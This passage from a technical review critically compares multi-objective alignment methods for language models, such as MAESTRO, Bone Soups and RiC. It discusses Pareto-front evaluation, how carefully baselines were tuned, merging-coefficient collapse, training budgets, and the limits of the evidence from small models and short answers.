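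Gu and colleagues offer a different explanation for summaries, where all their baselines covered only a small part of the front. They blame linear scalarization. ParetoHqD covered more of the front, so at least some trade-off was available. However, the front of their original dialogue data was convex, so weighted sums could reach it. They had to construct a special subset of the data to show weighted sums failing on a concave front.

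When a front is short, small errors in the average rewards can change the order of the results along it, and hypervolume depends heavily on a few points. This may be why MAESTRO's lead over Bone Soups on summaries was much smaller than the variation between its training runs. Measuring each reward's variance and the correlation between rewards before training would show whether a pair of objectives can distinguish the methods.

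### How carefully the baselines were tuned

A new method usually gets more tuning than its baselines, and some methods are very sensitive to their settings. For example, Lee and colleagues found that Bone Soups' front collapsed for some values of $b$, the share of the reward given to each expert's dominant objective. The collapse was clearest at 0.6, which they say is the value the original paper recommends.

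Xie and colleagues require a share above one half and had warned that a low share weakens control. The merging formula shows how quickly this becomes a problem. For two objectives, a user who puts all the weight on the first gets merging coefficients of

$$\left(\frac{b}{2b-1},\; -\frac{1-b}{2b-1}\right)$$

The coefficients on the two experts are (1.33, −0.33) at a share of 0.8, (1.75, −0.75) at 0.7, and (3, −2) at 0.6. At 0.6, the merged model is three times the first expert minus twice the second. This also amplifies any accidental difference between the experts and puts the merged model far from both. Shi and colleagues got a single repeated word when they merged parameters with weights of 5 and −4, so a collapse at 3 and −2 is not surprising.

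Lee and colleagues used a share of 0.7 in their main comparison, so MAESTRO's lead does not come from giving Bone Soups its worst setting. But they left out Bone Soups' final step, which moves each merged model further from the starting model. They explain that the published code tunes this step on validation data that overlap with the training data. Leaving it out is defensible, but it means that MAESTRO's lead is over a reduced version of Bone Soups.

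The comparison between MAESTRO and Bone Soups does hold up when the learning rate changes. Lee and colleagues trained both at three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest, and MAESTRO had the better front at each. They had to reimplement Panacea, and they chose its learning rate from three candidates using data separate from the final test. They ran RiC with its published settings, which Yang and colleagues had chosen for other datasets, so the results are weaker evidence of how well RiC could do on BeaverTails.

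Training budgets also differ greatly between papers. Rewarded Soups took 18.5 GPU hours in one of these comparisons and 924 in another. A baseline's score therefore depends on the particular implementation as much as on the method. Comparisons are most informative when an independent team tunes all the methods with the same effort. The RiC results, however, come from three teams that were each testing their own method, and each found that its own performed best.

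### Small models and short answers

Most of the evidence comes from models with about 7 billion parameters, and much of it from Llama-2 7B, which Meta released in 2023. Karouzos and Aletras trained a larger model, with 27 billion parameters, and PARM guided a frozen one with 65 billion. He and colleagues tried newer models, but these were not much larger than Llama-2 7B.

Model size could change the ranking of the methods in either direction. Larger models usually follow instructions better, which should help methods that put the preference vector in the prompt. But a model that has already had extensive safety training may be harder to move towards risky answers, as Zhong and colleagues found with finished chat models. Experiments with Llama-2 7B can't show which effect is stronger.

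The responses are also short. Lee and colleagues cap dialogue responses at 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred English words. He and colleagues use the same cap for dialogue and cap summaries at 48 tokens. These caps affect helpfulness in particular, because the helpfulness reward favours detailed answers. They also exclude tasks where a model must keep to one trade-off throughout a long document or a series of actions.

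Tests with many objectives are even less common, and Gu and colleagues note that larger numbers of objectives have received little attention. With three objectives, Lee and colleagues test 13 preference vectors and He and colleagues test 11, while a full grid with steps of 0.1 would have 66. Control could fail undetected in the large gaps between tested vectors. The largest tests were He and colleagues' game with six objectives and Panacea's experiment with ten styles, and neither scored newly written text.

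None of this is evidence of use in a product. He and colleagues present real-world use as a future possibility and suggest adding a module that translates ordinary language into preference vectors. Ren and colleagues developed COS-DPO partly for Amazon's product search, but their reported results come from public datasets. Xie and colleagues point to Bing Copilot, a Microsoft assistant that offered modes such as "More Balanced" and "More Creative". These modes suggest that some users want this kind of control, but they don't show that anyone trained the assistant on preference vectors, because a company could provide such modes with separate instructions or separate models.
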